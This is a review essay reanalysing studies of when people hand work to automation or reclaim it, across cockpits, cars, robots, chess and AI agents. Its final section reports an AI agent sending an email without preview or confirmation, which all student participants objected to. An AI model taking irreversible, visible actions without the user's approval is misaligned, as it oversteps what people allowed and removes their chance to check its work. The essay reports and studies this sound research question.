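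Voluntary handovers helped pilots understand what was going on. The researchers froze the simulation at intervals and asked questions such as which tasks had been automated in the previous round. With the opaque display, pilots scored 0.85 out of 1 on these comprehension questions when handovers were voluntary and 0.70 when they were forced. With the other display, they scored 0.82 and 0.57. The effect was large, but part of it may be memory, since a pilot who has pressed a switch should recall more easily which task it automated. On questions about the immediate state of the display, the same pilots did somewhat worse with voluntary handovers, perhaps because considering suggestions drew their attention from the instruments.

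The effect on trust is harder to interpret. Vogl and colleagues found significantly higher trust with voluntary handovers when they combined questionnaires, use of automation and eye movements, but not when they used the questionnaire ratings alone. The clearest difference on a single measure was that when pilots controlled the handovers, they spent less of their viewing time on the fuel task while it was automated.

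Pilots may have looked less at an automated task because they trusted the automation or because they were complacent. In the forced condition, they had another reason to keep looking, because the computer might return the task without asking. Their closer monitoring may have been preparation for that, whatever they thought of the automation.

Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handovers with an opaque display, but the case for the opaque display is weak. They conclude that the transparent display raised workload, yet pilots rated their workload at about 61 out of 100 with either display. They also conclude that the opaque display helped pilots anticipate what would happen next, yet pilots averaged 0.63 on questions about this with the transparent display and 0.29 with the opaque one. The mismatch may arise because these conclusions rest partly on composite scores from a statistical procedure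 that can reverse the direction of a scale. The finding that pilots understood more with voluntary handovers avoids this problem because it appears directly in their answers.

If pilots wanted to be rid of work, they would quickly accept most of a system's offers to take a task and ignore its suggestions to take the task back. Vogl and colleagues report the share of time for which pilots relied on automation, but not how often they accepted an offer or how quickly they responded. When handovers were voluntary, that share averaged 15 per cent with the opaque display and 9 per cent with the transparent one. When handovers were forced, it averaged 6 per cent with the opaque display and 14 per cent with the transparent one. Neither the type of handover nor its interaction with the display had a significant effect.

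These averages are lower than we would expect if pilots were eager to shed work, but very different behaviour could produce the same average. A pilot who followed every suggestion at once would have had about as much automation as in the forced condition, and so would a pilot who refused most offers but kept a task automated for a long time after accepting one. The automation was designed to be only about 80 per cent reliable at most tasks, so pilots had good reason to keep some of the work even when busy.

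With voluntary handovers and the opaque display, pilots used automation for an average of 15 per cent of the time, but the standard deviation was 28 percentage points, so the average probably describes few of them well. The results would have been almost exactly the same if 21 pilots had automated 5 per cent of the time and three had automated 85 per cent. The actual distribution may have been different, but it must have been very uneven, with many pilots using little automation and a few using a great deal. With forced handovers and the same display, the standard deviation was only 6 points.

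### Matching the moment of handover

None of these experiments isolates the effect of who starts a transfer on how long the operator leaves the task automated. Montgomery's students could take the gauges back whenever they liked, but the computer took them at different times than the students would have chosen. Bailey and colleagues used yoking to match the timing of transfers, but ended every spell of automation after ten seconds. The Army pilots who had not chosen a handover could not undo it either.

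An experiment could combine Montgomery's free return with yoking. One student would decide when to hand over the gauges, and the computer would take them from a second student at the same moments. Either student could take them back with one key press, and the computer would not take them again before the next scheduled handover. Researchers would start timing once the reservoirs had been steady for, say, five updates, to measure only the delay after the reason for automation had passed.

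The competing explanations predict different results. If operators compare their trust in the machine with their self-confidence, a takeover that signals poor performance could lower their confidence and delay their return to manual control. If students lose track of the gauges because they did not make the transfer, the student whose machine took over should also be slower to return, but a reminder should remove most of the difference. If people stick with choices because they made them, the student who chose the handover should take longer to reverse it.

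If the delay comes only from the work of switching back, it should be about the same for both students, since they must press the same key and resume watching the same gauges. It should also be about the same if students simply prefer the current arrangement. Making the return easier, or telling students how long they could expect to keep the gauges, would help separate these two explanations.

The same simulation could measure immediate shedding by offering automation once, without repeated tones or changing colours, and recording whether and when the student accepted. Some offers would have to come while the reservoirs were steady, because a student who accepts only when the water is draining may be asking for temporary help. A student who also accepts in calm periods and never takes the gauges back is shedding the task.

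## Whether operators hand over when the work becomes too much

If operators keep a task because they do it well, they should use automation more as the work gets harder, as they tire and as they make more errors. But in Montgomery's study, difficulty had no significant effect on automation use when the students made every transfer of control themselves.

But harder work gives an operator who cares only about accuracy more reason to hand over only if it increases the machine's lead, and difficulty may affect the machine too. Suppose a person gets 80 per cent of easy cases right and a machine gets 85, while on hard cases they get 50 and 55. The machine leads by five points either way, so this operator has no more reason to hand over the hard cases than the easy ones. If the machine stays at 85 on the hard cases, its lead grows to 35 points, and handing over is worthwhile unless the transfer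 is very burdensome. Transfers may be more burdensome when the operator is busy, as Harris, Hancock and Arthur point out in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a US Navy report edited by Morrison (1993).

### Eight students in a tiring session

Harris and colleagues had eight psychology students spend 100 minutes on a set of cockpit-like tasks. The students tracked a target with a joystick, switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks near 2,500 gallons, and responded to lights and gauges. During two 20-minute periods, starting 20 and 60 minutes into the session, they could press a button to hand the tracking to the computer or take it back. The rest of the time they tracked by hand. In one of the two periods, a bar graph showed the current workload and a forecast for the next two minutes.

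The students performed worse in the second period. Their average fuel error rose from 522 to 1,178 gallons, and they responded more slowly to a red warning light. They also reported in questionnaires that they had less energy at the end of the session than at the start. Yet their average use of the automation fell from 280 seconds to 168, out of a possible 1,200. It should have risen if people hand over when the work becomes too much. The forecast did not encourage them to hand over either. They used the automation for an average of 197 seconds with the forecast and 252 without it.

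Neither difference was statistically significant, and with so few students either could easily be due to one person. An average fall of 112 seconds adds up to 896 seconds across eight students, or just under 15 minutes, so a single student who automated tracking for 15 minutes in the first period and never in the second would account for all of it. The difference between having a forecast and not having one adds up to only 440 seconds. Harris and colleagues report that the students varied greatly in how they used the automation, so one or two of them may well have determined the averages.

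The students who managed fuel worst in the first period used automation more than the others, but those who managed fuel worst in the second period used little automation. Harris and colleagues conclude that fatigue makes operators less able to use optional automation. If so, designers cannot rely on tired operators to use automation when they most need it.

Eight people are too few to establish this. With a group that small, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 to reach the usual level of significance, and the researchers don't report a correlation for either period. Cause and effect could also run the other way. Students who kept tracking by hand had less attention left for the fuel, which might have caused their large fuel errors in the second period. Fatigue may also not have been the only difference between the periods, since the researchers varied the workload over the session.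 The experiment provides no evidence that tired people rush to hand over their work, but it cannot establish that fatigue makes them keep it.

### Harder work without lower self-confidence

Patton's (2023) Colorado State University dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reports three larger experiments. In the first, 155 students worked in a simulated warehouse, where they had to dispatch a truck within three seconds of it filling up while matching packages by their four-letter codes. The harder version used codes made of similar-looking letters, such as O, Q and C.

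An automated alert signalled when a truck was ready and was right about 86 per cent of the time. The students still had to dispatch the truck themselves. They tried each version of the work with and without the alert, then chose whether to use it in one more block.

The harder codes lowered correct matches from 93 to 81 per cent and correct dispatches from 63 to 57 per cent, and students rated their workload slightly higher. But difficulty did not significantly change how many students chose the alert (60 per cent in one version and 55 per cent in the other) or how confident they were in dispatching trucks without help (an average of 6.55 out of 10 in the easy version and 6.33 in the hard one).

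This is what we would expect if difficulty affects automation use only by lowering self-confidence. The students did worse but did not feel much less capable, so they had little new reason to want help. The evidence would be stronger if the alert had helped with the package codes, which were the part of the work that became harder. Students may not have realised that the harder codes were also making them worse at dispatching trucks.

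Differences between students support Lee and Moray's view that people weigh trust against self-confidence. Students who never chose the alert trusted it less than those who chose it once or both times. They were also the most self-confident, while those who chose it both times were the least.

But the averages do not fit a strict rule that people automate only when their trust exceeds their self-confidence. Self-confidence was about one point higher than trust in both versions, yet more than half of the choices favoured the alert. Students may have accepted help they didn't greatly trust because it left them in control of the truck. Since they kept control either way, turning down the alert is not quite the same as refusing to hand over a task.

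Students who worked by hand first and then with the alert chose it more often than those who had the alert first. Patton suggests that starting by hand made the benefit of the alert more obvious. The effect may also reflect status-quo retention, because the students who began by hand already had the alert on just before they chose, while the others had just been working without it. The gap between self-confidence and trust was nearly the same in both groups, so weighing one against the other does not explain the effect.

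### Looking for a hostile ship

In the other two experiments, the difficulty was in the task that the automation helped with. Participants moved a ship around a screen and watched how other ships moved in response. One of those ships was hostile, and participants had to identify it and decide whether it was hunting or shadowing them. An automated aid could highlight suspicious ships, but participants made the final decision.

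Patton's second experiment, with 50 people in the analysis, used 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships. Participants first worked without the aid, then with it, and finally chose whether to use it on each of eight trials. The aid was off at the start of each of these trials, so anyone who did nothing worked without it.

Participants used the aid on 52 per cent of trials with five ships and 63 per cent with 20. That difference was significant when Patton compared only these two conditions, but automation use did not differ significantly across all four. Difficulty therefore had at most a small effect.

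A small effect may have been reasonable, because the aid also did worse with more ships, highlighting the hostile ship 89 per cent of the time with five ships and 62 per cent with 20. In the earlier blocks, the aid had raised participants' overall accuracy from 26 to 43 per cent, and this benefit did not differ significantly with the number of ships. Someone who wanted only to be accurate should therefore have used the aid at every level of difficulty. It is puzzling that people turned it down so often, even in the easy trials.

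The third experiment had 86 people in the analysis and a wider range of difficulty, with 2, 15 or 28 other ships. This time, automation use rose sharply between the easiest condition and the middle one:

| Other ships | Accuracy | Rated difficulty (1 to 5) | Trust | Self-confidence | Automation use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 15 | 56% | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 78% |
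| 28 | 49% | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 83% |

The accuracy figures combine trials with and without the aid. With 2 ships, participants' trust and self-confidence ratings were almost equal, and they used the aid a little less than half the time. When the number of ships rose from 2 to 15, trust barely changed but self-confidence fell by almost a point, and participants used the aid much more often. From 15 to 28 ships, neither self-confidence nor automation use changed significantly. The averages therefore fit the trust-against-confidence rule quite well.

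Patton also tested whether people respond to how hard a task is or to how hard it feels. Half the participants saw 2 ships before they saw 15, and the other half saw 28 first. This was meant to make the same 15 ships feel harder to the first group, but the two groups rated the difficulty similarly, at 3.97 and 4.15, and their use of the aid did not differ significantly either. The experiment therefore could not show what happens when only the feeling of difficulty changes.

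In a statistical model that included the number of ships, perceived workload, perceived difficulty, trust and self-confidence, only the number of ships and self-confidence predicted automation use. The model shows no separate effect of perceived workload. Patton concludes that perceived workload influenced use because the two rose together across the three conditions, but the number of ships rose too.

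The number of ships affected participants' choices even after the model accounted for trust and self-confidence. This qualifies the rule, because difficulty should have no separate effect if it works only by changing those two ratings. Participants may have taken a crowded screen as a sign that they should accept help, whatever they thought of their own ability. The ratings may also have been too rough to capture their confidence on each trial, since participants gave them only after each block of choices.

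### A second task, or a prompt

Taking on another task gives people a clearer reason to hand work over, because they can use the attention this frees. In the first experiment in *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals*, 36 students had to pick out brief lines on a screen and brief tones in their earphones, with help from automation that was right 90 per cent of the time. At the highest level of automation they could choose, the computer made each decision and the student had three seconds to veto it. Students used this level 30 per cent of the time when they were responsible for only the lines or only the tones, and 41 per cent of the time when they were responsible for both.

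Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Offloading under cognitive load*, tested whether people are still reluctant to give tasks to algorithms when their attention is strained. Participants tracked several moving targets among distractors, first alone and then with the option of giving any number of targets to an algorithm. They were willing to hand over part of the task. A follow-up, *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*, found that people were more willing to hand over tracking when they had another task available, and when they knew what the algorithm could do.

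Operators under heavy load may still need a reminder to hand tasks over. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) studied 17 US Army aviators in a simulation with four simultaneous tasks. The aviators could automate any task at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance fell below a threshold. Unlike the earlier Army study, this one counted prompted and unprompted handovers separately.

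Pilots were more likely to follow a prompt to hand over when they reported a higher workload. Unprompted handovers were more common for target tracking and fuel management. Trust questionnaire scores predicted neither kind of handover. This is only weak evidence against the trust-against-confidence rule, because there were few pilots and the analysis did not include their self-confidence.

Automation improved the pilots' scores but did not significantly reduce the workload they reported. A ten-point increase in the percentage of time a task was automated was associated with a gain of about one point in its score. If pilots feel little relief after handing over a task, they have less reason to do it again when they are busy. Time in automation was also more strongly associated with unprompted handovers than with prompted ones. Pilots may stick with their own decisions more than with the system's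 suggestions, or they may automate a task unprompted when they expect to need help for longer.

Asking people what they would do has produced less useful evidence. In *Adaptive Task Allocation Preferences in Different Workload Scenarios in Driving Automation Systems*, Taylor, Garcia and colleagues showed 156 people photographs and videos of easy and demanding drives, and asked which tasks, such as steering or changing lanes, they would do themselves and which they would leave to the car.

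The study by Taylor and colleagues does not establish whether people would hand more tasks to the car when driving is demanding, because its reported findings conflict. In the results for the photographs, participants left 35 per cent of tasks to the car on easy drives and 30 per cent on demanding ones, but Taylor and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in their discussion. Their figures for the videos also conflict. Participants wanted to decide for themselves whether they or the car did each task more often in the demanding videos (74 per cent) than in the easy ones (67 per cent). But they did not rate the workload in the demanding videos as higher overall, so workload may not explain the difference.

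### Feeling capable and being capable

The evidence links keeping control mainly to how capable people feel, which does not always match how well they perform. In Patton's second experiment, participants' accuracy without the aid had almost no correlation with their later use of it (0.007), so those who were worst at finding the hostile ship were no more likely to seek help than those who were best. In the third experiment, self-confidence had a correlation of −0.28 with automation use, meaning that people who felt more capable tended to use the aid less.

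Earlier studies that Patton reviews had similar results. Riley found that people's use of automation was related to their self-confidence but not to their accuracy by hand, and that self-confidence was a poor guide to competence. De Vries and colleagues gave people a route-planning task with an optional aid, and those who planned badly by hand were no more likely than others to use the aid.

These findings do not mean that ability has no influence. In the third experiment, self-confidence had a correlation of 0.34 with accuracy, so people had some idea of how well they were doing. If ability affects automation use only through self-confidence, we can estimate the correlation between ability and use by multiplying the two figures:

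0.34 × (−0.28) ≈ −0.10

An effect this small would be very hard to detect in the second experiment. With 50 people, a correlation of 0.007 is compatible with true values from about −0.27 to 0.28. The measure of ability was also rough, because each person completed only 16 trials without the aid. Someone with a true accuracy of 26 per cent could easily score 15 or 37 per cent by chance. Better measurements might reveal a weak link between ability and keeping control.

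People also seem to respond more to changes in the task than to how their skill compares with other people's. The average participant in the third experiment used the aid much more with 15 ships than with two. A screen with 15 ships is obviously harder, and participants could watch their score fall. They would find it harder to judge whether they are good at the task, or how much the aid would improve their results. Patton told participants whether each answer was right, but not whether a wrong answer was their fault or the aid's.

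Li and colleagues propose that difficulty changes whether people delegate by changing how they see their own ability. The third experiment fits this proposal, since self-confidence was lower and automation use higher with 15 ships than with 2. In the warehouse, performance declined, but self-confidence did not fall significantly and automation use did not change. Operators who don't notice their performance slipping may therefore keep the task longer than they should.

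However, self-confidence has only a modest correlation with automation use (−0.28), accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation. Trust minus self-confidence has a correlation of 0.32, accounting for about 10 per cent, so adding trust improves the prediction only slightly. Trust alone had a correlation of 0.12, close to the average of 0.13 in Patton's review of studies of automation that is always on. Most of the variation must come from something other than these ratings, or from the difficulty of measuring trust and self-confidence.

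The correlations also don't show that feeling capable causes people to keep control. Participants in the first and third experiments rated their self-confidence after choosing whether to use the automation. Someone who had just worked without help might have felt more confident as a result, as Gao and Lee's operators did when they took manual control. To find out which causes which, a researcher would have to change people's self-confidence before they chose, while keeping the task and the automation the same.

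### Confidence in one's own attention

People may also judge how much work they can handle from a more general view of their own abilities. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* compared students with low and high attentional control scores. The scores came from a questionnaire, so they partly reflect how well the students believed they could direct their attention.

The researchers first gave the questionnaire to 303 students and asked how much computer assistance, from none to full computer control, they would want in an imaginary detection task. The lowest-scoring quarter wanted 67.5 per cent assistance on average, compared with 61.5 per cent for the highest-scoring quarter. The difference was small but statistically significant.

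Attentional control predicted what people said they wanted better than what they did. In the experiment with lines and tones, 18 low scorers spent about 44 per cent of the time at the highest available level of automation, compared with 29 per cent for 18 high scorers. The high scorers worked entirely by hand 30 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the low scorers. Both differences are in the expected direction, but the overall test of whether the two groups chose different levels was far from significant.

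The high scorers had no obvious advantage that would justify keeping more of the work. Overall, they were not significantly better than the low scorers at telling targets from non-targets. In a second experiment, the researchers assigned 32 other students to either a low or a high level of automation. The high level improved detection, and students with better attentional control did not benefit significantly less from it.

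When high scorers in the first experiment were responsible only for the lines, they rated their workload at 51 out of 100, compared with 42 for the low scorers. The researchers suggest that the high scorers may have given higher ratings because they spent more time working without help from the computer.

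## Whether the same tendencies appear with cars, robots and AI systems

Drivers, robot operators and people who use AI agents also divide tasks with machines, but most studies of them were not designed to test the two tendencies. A study can reveal status-quo retention only if people are free to change who has control, and immediate shedding only if they are free to refuse a handover. Driving studies rarely meet these conditions, because a warning or an instruction usually tells drivers when to switch. Robot operators have had more freedom, and some switched control far more often than the operators of the simulated orange juice plant.

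### Drivers who took over late

*Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015) describes three experiments with prototype automated cars on test tracks. In the second, 56 people each spent three hours in a car that steered and controlled its own speed but needed the driver to watch the road. An experimenter in the car gave them tasks such as sending an email. In some sessions, the experimenter made the car drift out of its lane while the driver was busy.

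Only 1 of 54 drivers had to be told to take over when a visual alert and a signal through the seat accompanied the drift, compared with 23 of 49 drivers who received no alert. Those who took over without being told needed an average of 2.4 seconds with the alert and 4.4 seconds without it. At the experiment's speed of 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 54 metres in those two extra seconds.

These drivers clearly persisted with automation, since they left the car in control when it was plainly failing. The large effect of the alert suggests that they had not noticed the drift, since taking the wheel was just as easy without an alert. But the alert also signalled that something was wrong, so it could have prompted drivers who had noticed the drift and trusted the car to correct it. The experimenter had also deliberately drawn their attention from the road, so the figure of 23 in 49 does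 not indicate how often drivers would miss a drift if they chose when to look away.

Some of the drivers also received a prompt whenever they had looked away from the road for two or seven seconds. They took an average of 2.4 seconds to respond in the first hour and 3.0 seconds in the second and third. Reminders may therefore become less effective over time, particularly when, as here, nothing is wrong when they arrive.

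Drivers who get a long warning tend to use most of it. In Blanco and colleagues' third experiment, 25 people could use a tablet freely while the car drove. When they got an urgent alert to turn the automation off immediately, they took over in about 2 seconds. When the alert began with an instruction to prepare and showed a countdown, they took 17 seconds.

*Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control* (Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, 2016) found the same habit among 20 drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Iowa. Before a highway exit, the car gave 30 seconds' warning in three stages of increasing urgency. The largest group of drivers took over after an average of 22 seconds, when the last stage had already begun.

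Schwarz and colleagues also found that drivers needed 15 to 25 seconds after taking over to drive normally again. Someone who took over after 22 seconds had only about 8 seconds left before the exit, so by this standard most of that group kept the automation on too long. But they had little way of knowing this, and the researchers had given them a reason to wait by promising $15 to anyone who scored 100 points answering trivia questions while the car drove.

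The 15 to 25 seconds of unsteady driving are also a much larger deterrent to switching than a key press. They make it unattractive to take the wheel for a minute and then hand it back, even for someone who enjoys driving. A driver who leaves the automation on through a short stretch of easy road may simply be avoiding two transfers of control.

### How soon drivers gave control back

After driving manually, Blanco and colleagues' participants took less than 4.6 seconds on average to release control once the automation became available again. Of the results from cars, this looks the most like immediate shedding. In the third experiment, drivers who had turned the automation back on let go of the steering after 1.4 seconds if the earlier warning had been gradual, and after 2.7 seconds if it had been an urgent alert about a box in the road. Blanco and colleagues suggest that the more serious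 event made drivers more sceptical, although the drivers still rated their trust as high.

Participants may well have returned to automation quickly for reasons other than wanting to avoid driving. They had come to try out an automated car, and the researchers had taught them how to recognise when the automation was ready. They could go back to an email or a tablet once the car was driving, and the experiment did not reward them for driving manually. A fairer test would reward manual driving, as Montgomery's experiment rewarded manual control of the gauges.

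Drivers may also have seen automation as normal and the takeover as an interruption. The car had done most of the driving, so turning the automation back on restored what they were used to. A fast handover could therefore reflect either a preference for the familiar or an eagerness to stop driving, and speed alone is not enough to tell which.

The Iowa simulator study gives limited evidence about when drivers choose to return control to the automation. Schwarz and colleagues timed how long drivers took to hand control back after a chime and a sign prompted them to turn the automation on. This measures how promptly drivers followed the cue. We can't tell from it whether they would have handed over earlier, or kept driving, without one. The researchers also told drivers to engage the automation as soon as they reached highway speed, so they could not observe who would have preferred to drive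 from the start.

The time drivers spent in manual mode varied with age and sex. In a sharp curve, young men spent significantly less time in manual mode than the other drivers. Each combination of age and sex had five people, so one or two individuals could easily account for this difference. Longer manual driving also doesn't necessarily mean that a driver wanted to drive more, because drivers who waited for the cue to hand back control would have spent longer in manual mode than those who handed it back early.

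The simulator study does contain indirect evidence about optional takeovers. Each driver made two half-hour trips, and on one of them the car could handle missing lane lines and the sharp curve without asking for help. Drivers were free to take over anyway. Schwarz and colleagues report how long each event lasted for the four groups of drivers:

| Event | Duration when the car needed no help | Duration when the car requested a takeover |
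|---|---|---|
| Missing lane lines | 43 seconds in every group | 46 to 48 seconds |
| Sharp curve | 84 seconds in every group | 89 to 106 seconds |

When the car needed no help, the standard deviation of the durations was 0.0 seconds. People do not drive that uniformly, so it appears nobody drove through either event by hand. After a takeover request, the standard deviation within a group reached 11 seconds.

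No driver took over unprompted in either situation, though both might have worried a driver. Leaving the car in control was reasonable, because the car was handling both situations and the trivia game paid only while the car drove. Drivers also may not have made a decision. They looked at the road ahead for only about 10 to 30 per cent of the time during these two events, so some may not have seen that the lane lines had disappeared.

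### Robot operators who switched more than they needed to

Remote-controlled robots give operators a freer choice. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes experiments in which operators could drive a robot with a joypad or click on a map and let it find its own way, switching between the two with one button. In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot from one end of a small maze to the other and back.

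On one stretch of each trip, artificial noise disrupted the robot's sensors, so manual driving was the better choice. On another, the operator had to judge whether pairs of drawings showed the same object, which made autonomy the better choice. The robot crossed both stretches on the way out and again, in reverse order, on the way back. An operator could therefore have used the better mode all four times by switching only two or three times.

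Chiou and colleagues compared three arrangements, in which the operator, the software or both could switch modes. A second experiment used a real robot in an office building, with 12 people and no software-only version. The averages for each run were:

| Robot | Who could switch | Switches | Made by software | Seconds to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Operator | 10.4 | 0 | 419 |
| Simulated | Both | 13.6 | 1.3 | 374 |
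| Simulated | Software | 3.1 | 3.1 | 392 |
| Real | Operator | 9.1 | 0 | 328 |
| Real | Both | 15.1 | 3.4 | 350 |

With the simulated robot, operators who made every transfer switched about once every 40 seconds, some three to five times as often as the layout required. This is the opposite of a tendency to stay in the current mode. The extra switching did not obviously harm them, since those who switched more scored neither better nor worse. One button press switched modes, and the result was visible at once on the video feed, so conditions that might discourage switching were mostly absent. The number of switches also varied widely between operators, with a standard deviation of 8.6.

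The runs in which only the operator could switch and those in which the software could too were seven months apart, yet the numbers of switches in the two were strongly correlated, at 0.85. The correlation for the share of time an operator spent in autonomy was only 0.20. How often someone switches therefore looks like a stable personal style, but a preference for manual or automatic control does not. The finding about preference is uncertain, because with 15 people a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.65.

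That uncertainty matters because Chiou and colleagues believe that operators instinctively return to a preferred mode. In an earlier analysis, they identified this preference as one of three reasons for switching, along with the situation and a drop in performance. If the preference were strong and lasting, people who mostly drove by hand in one session should have done so in the other. The preference may be weaker than the other two reasons, or it may have changed once operators knew that the software could step in.

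Operators finished the simulated course faster when the software could switch as well, but they had practised the course seven months before. The advantage disappeared in the second experiment, where the researchers varied the order of the conditions. Chiou and colleagues think the operator and the software were competing for control.

The switch counts support this. With the real robot, operators made 9.1 switches when only they could switch. When the software could switch too, operators made 11.7 and the software made 3.4. If the operators' 2.6 extra switches were all reversals, they undid about three quarters of the software's switches. The totals cannot confirm this because they do not show the order of the switches. Still, they are hard to reconcile with people accepting whatever arrangement the software switches to.

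Montgomery's students, by contrast, left the gauges automated for long periods after the computer had taken them over. But the gauges were a side task, while moving the robot was the operator's main job, and a wrong turn showed on the screen immediately. People may be quicker to reverse a transfer when it affects what they are watching. The robot's software could hand control to the operator as well as take it, so some reversals may have put the robot back into autonomy.

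### The caregiver's robot

In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021), Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues asked 20 people to play a caregiver visiting an older person through a robot with a screen and camera. In one mode, participants steered the robot while it slowed near obstacles. In the other, they picked a destination on a map and the robot drove there.

About four participants kept to the familiar arrow keys for steering, although the researchers had provided a mouse-controlled pointer as the main method. Their choice shows a preference for controls they already knew, which might make someone slow to try automation. It does not show that they were holding on to manual control, because both methods belonged to the same mode and left the steering to the person, and participants could not switch to the map while in that mode.

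Participants could also switch from automation to manual steering by clicking on the video image, which cancelled the robot's journey, and 12 of the 20 did. Those who switched did so about twice per trial, for reasons that included the robot getting stuck, stopping at the wrong angle and moving in a way they did not understand. Three of the 12 switched during a simple visit and nine during a more complicated one.

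Six of the 12 participants who took over returned to autonomous navigation after fixing the problem, and the other six kept alternating until they finished. None of the 12 stayed in manual control for good, and most participants did not simply leave the robot to drive. Those who switched used each mode for what it did well, as an operator who loses almost nothing by switching should. The remaining eight never switched, but they may have had no reason to, since the robot sometimes completed the journey without trouble.

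Whether switching helped is less clear. In the complicated visit, 10 people completed every part in the steering mode and 11 in the autonomous mode, but the researchers counted a visit as steered if the participant had done more than half of it by hand. A person who began with the map and rescued the visit by steering could therefore count as a success for steering. Participants thought they performed better with autonomous navigation in the simple visit and better with steering in the complicated one, so those who took over acted in line with the group's overall judgment of the two modes.

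### When the robot signals that it needs help

Operators who are busy with something else may not notice that a robot is in trouble. In *Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy*, Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues had seven people play a card-matching game on one screen while a simulated robot searched a maze for tennis balls on another. The researchers had stopped the robot's training early, so it sometimes got stuck.

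In one two-minute round, participants pressed the space bar to take control of the robot and pressed it again to give control back. In the other, the robot sounded an alarm when it reached a position where its estimate of the best move was unreliable, then waited for the person to enter a move. It resumed by itself if it could handle the next position.

The robot found an average of 24.0 balls when it triggered the handovers and 19.3 when the person did. Participants also matched slightly more cards with the alarm, 19.1 against 16.9, but that difference was not significant. Crockett and colleagues noticed that people who kept checking on the robot did worse at the card game, while those absorbed in the cards left the robot stuck for longer. The second group stayed in automation, apparently because their attention was on the cards, but the researchers do not report how many people did this.

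Late takeovers may not account for the whole difference of almost five balls, because the two rounds also differed in how control went back to the robot. Participants who took over themselves had to decide when to let go, and could lose time by steering for longer than necessary. With the alarm, the robot determined this after every move. A third version, with an alarm to start human control and a key press to end it, would separate the effect of late takeovers from that of late returns.

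The advantage also depended on how well the robot could identify its own weak points. In earlier simulations, the method behind the alarm caught 83 per cent of the moves that would have led the robot astray, while the worst of four methods tested did much less well. This result concerns performance, so it is compatible with the finding that Army aviators understood their automation better when they controlled the handovers.

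### Chess with a choice on every turn

*Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) studied role switching between a person and an AI partner in a form of chess that splits each move in two. One partner, the "brain", names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the other, the "hand", decides where to move it. Eight chess club members each played a full game with an AI partner and chose their role before every turn.

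After excluding opening moves and positions where the choice no longer mattered, the researchers had 381 choices. Players changed role in 133 of them (35 per cent) and kept it in 248. Each turn required a new choice, so players could not keep a role by doing nothing. This rules out the possibility that they stayed because they never thought of switching, but they may have stayed because of preference, habit or the effort of choosing.

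Nargund and colleagues suggest that the effort of choosing led to inertia. Players had to assess the position and imagine how the move would turn out in each role, and they could skip the second step by repeating their previous choice. The totals seem at first to fit this explanation. Players chose the hand 192 times and the brain 189 times, but they switched on only 35 per cent of turns, whereas tossing a coin each turn would have led them to switch on about half.

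But steady preferences would produce the same figure. If a player chooses one role with probability p on every turn, regardless of the previous turn, the probability of a switch is

2p(1 − p).

A player who chooses the hand with probability 0.78 each time, regardless of their previous choice, would switch 34 per cent of the time. If half the players favoured the hand this strongly and the other half favoured the brain as strongly, the totals would be almost even and the switching rate would be close to the observed one, even without inertia. The interviews suggest players had such preferences. One favoured the brain to limit risk, and another defaulted to the hand unless they had a particular move in mind.

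The game itself could also create runs of the same choice. Players often took the hand in the opening, when there were many reasonable moves and the AI could narrow them down, and took the brain when they had a valuable piece to defend. These situations last several turns. To test for inertia, a researcher would have to compare turns by the same player in similar positions and check whether the previous role still made a difference. The totals may also depend heavily on a few people, since the longest game lasted 115 moves and the shortest 19.

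Players seem to have deliberated before changing roles. Their gaze wandered more widely before a change, and they changed more often in positions where a single move could decide the game. Their moves after a change were worse by about a tenth of a pawn on a chess engine's scale. Changing roles may have caused this, but harder positions lead to worse moves whether or not the player has changed roles.

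The researchers also trained a model to predict switches from players' gaze, facial expressions and the state of the game. It was right 64.7 per cent of the time. Always predicting that players would keep their role would have been right on about 65 per cent of turns in the same games. The comparison is rough because the model made its predictions second by second, not turn by turn, but it gives little reason to think that these signals help much in predicting when people will switch.

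The study can test only one of the two tendencies. The player and the AI shared the move in both roles, so no player had full control to keep or handed over the whole task. A better comparison with typical automation would have half the players choose a role on every turn and the other half stay in their last role until they pressed a key. If the second group switched much less, the default would be responsible, whether through status quo bias or because players forgot they could switch.

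Before playing, seven of the eight players said they would rather be the brain when paired with a partner of similar strength, but stated preferences matched behaviour for only three of them. People's answers about how they would like to share work with an AI system therefore need checking against their choices.

### Regret after delegating to an AI agent

An AI agent can give advice and also carry out tasks, such as sending an email or changing a file. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use the agent OpenClaw for five everyday jobs. It found a payment deadline among some documents, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared internship offers, planned a schedule, and checked whether an assignment was ready to submit. After each job, the students rated the agent on several five-point scales.

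Students wanted the agent to ask before acting much more for the email (an average rating of 4.65) than for the other jobs (2.40 to 2.85). They also trusted it less with the email, rating their trust at 3.10, compared with at least 3.80 for the other jobs. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the message without showing a preview or asking for confirmation. One of them had told the agent to send it but still thought it should have paused first.

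Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that people regret what the agent did without permission even when it did the job well. They argue that it comes from actions that cannot be undone and that other people can see, not simply from high stakes. Submitting the wrong file could have damaged the students' grades, but they had little wish to approve the agent's check of their assignment because they could inspect its answer before doing anything.

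Students also rated the email less successful than the other jobs, giving it 3.70 while every other job scored at least 4.30. Some of the lost trust may therefore have come from the email's lower quality. A fairer comparison would have the agent write equally good emails and ask for confirmation in only half the cases.

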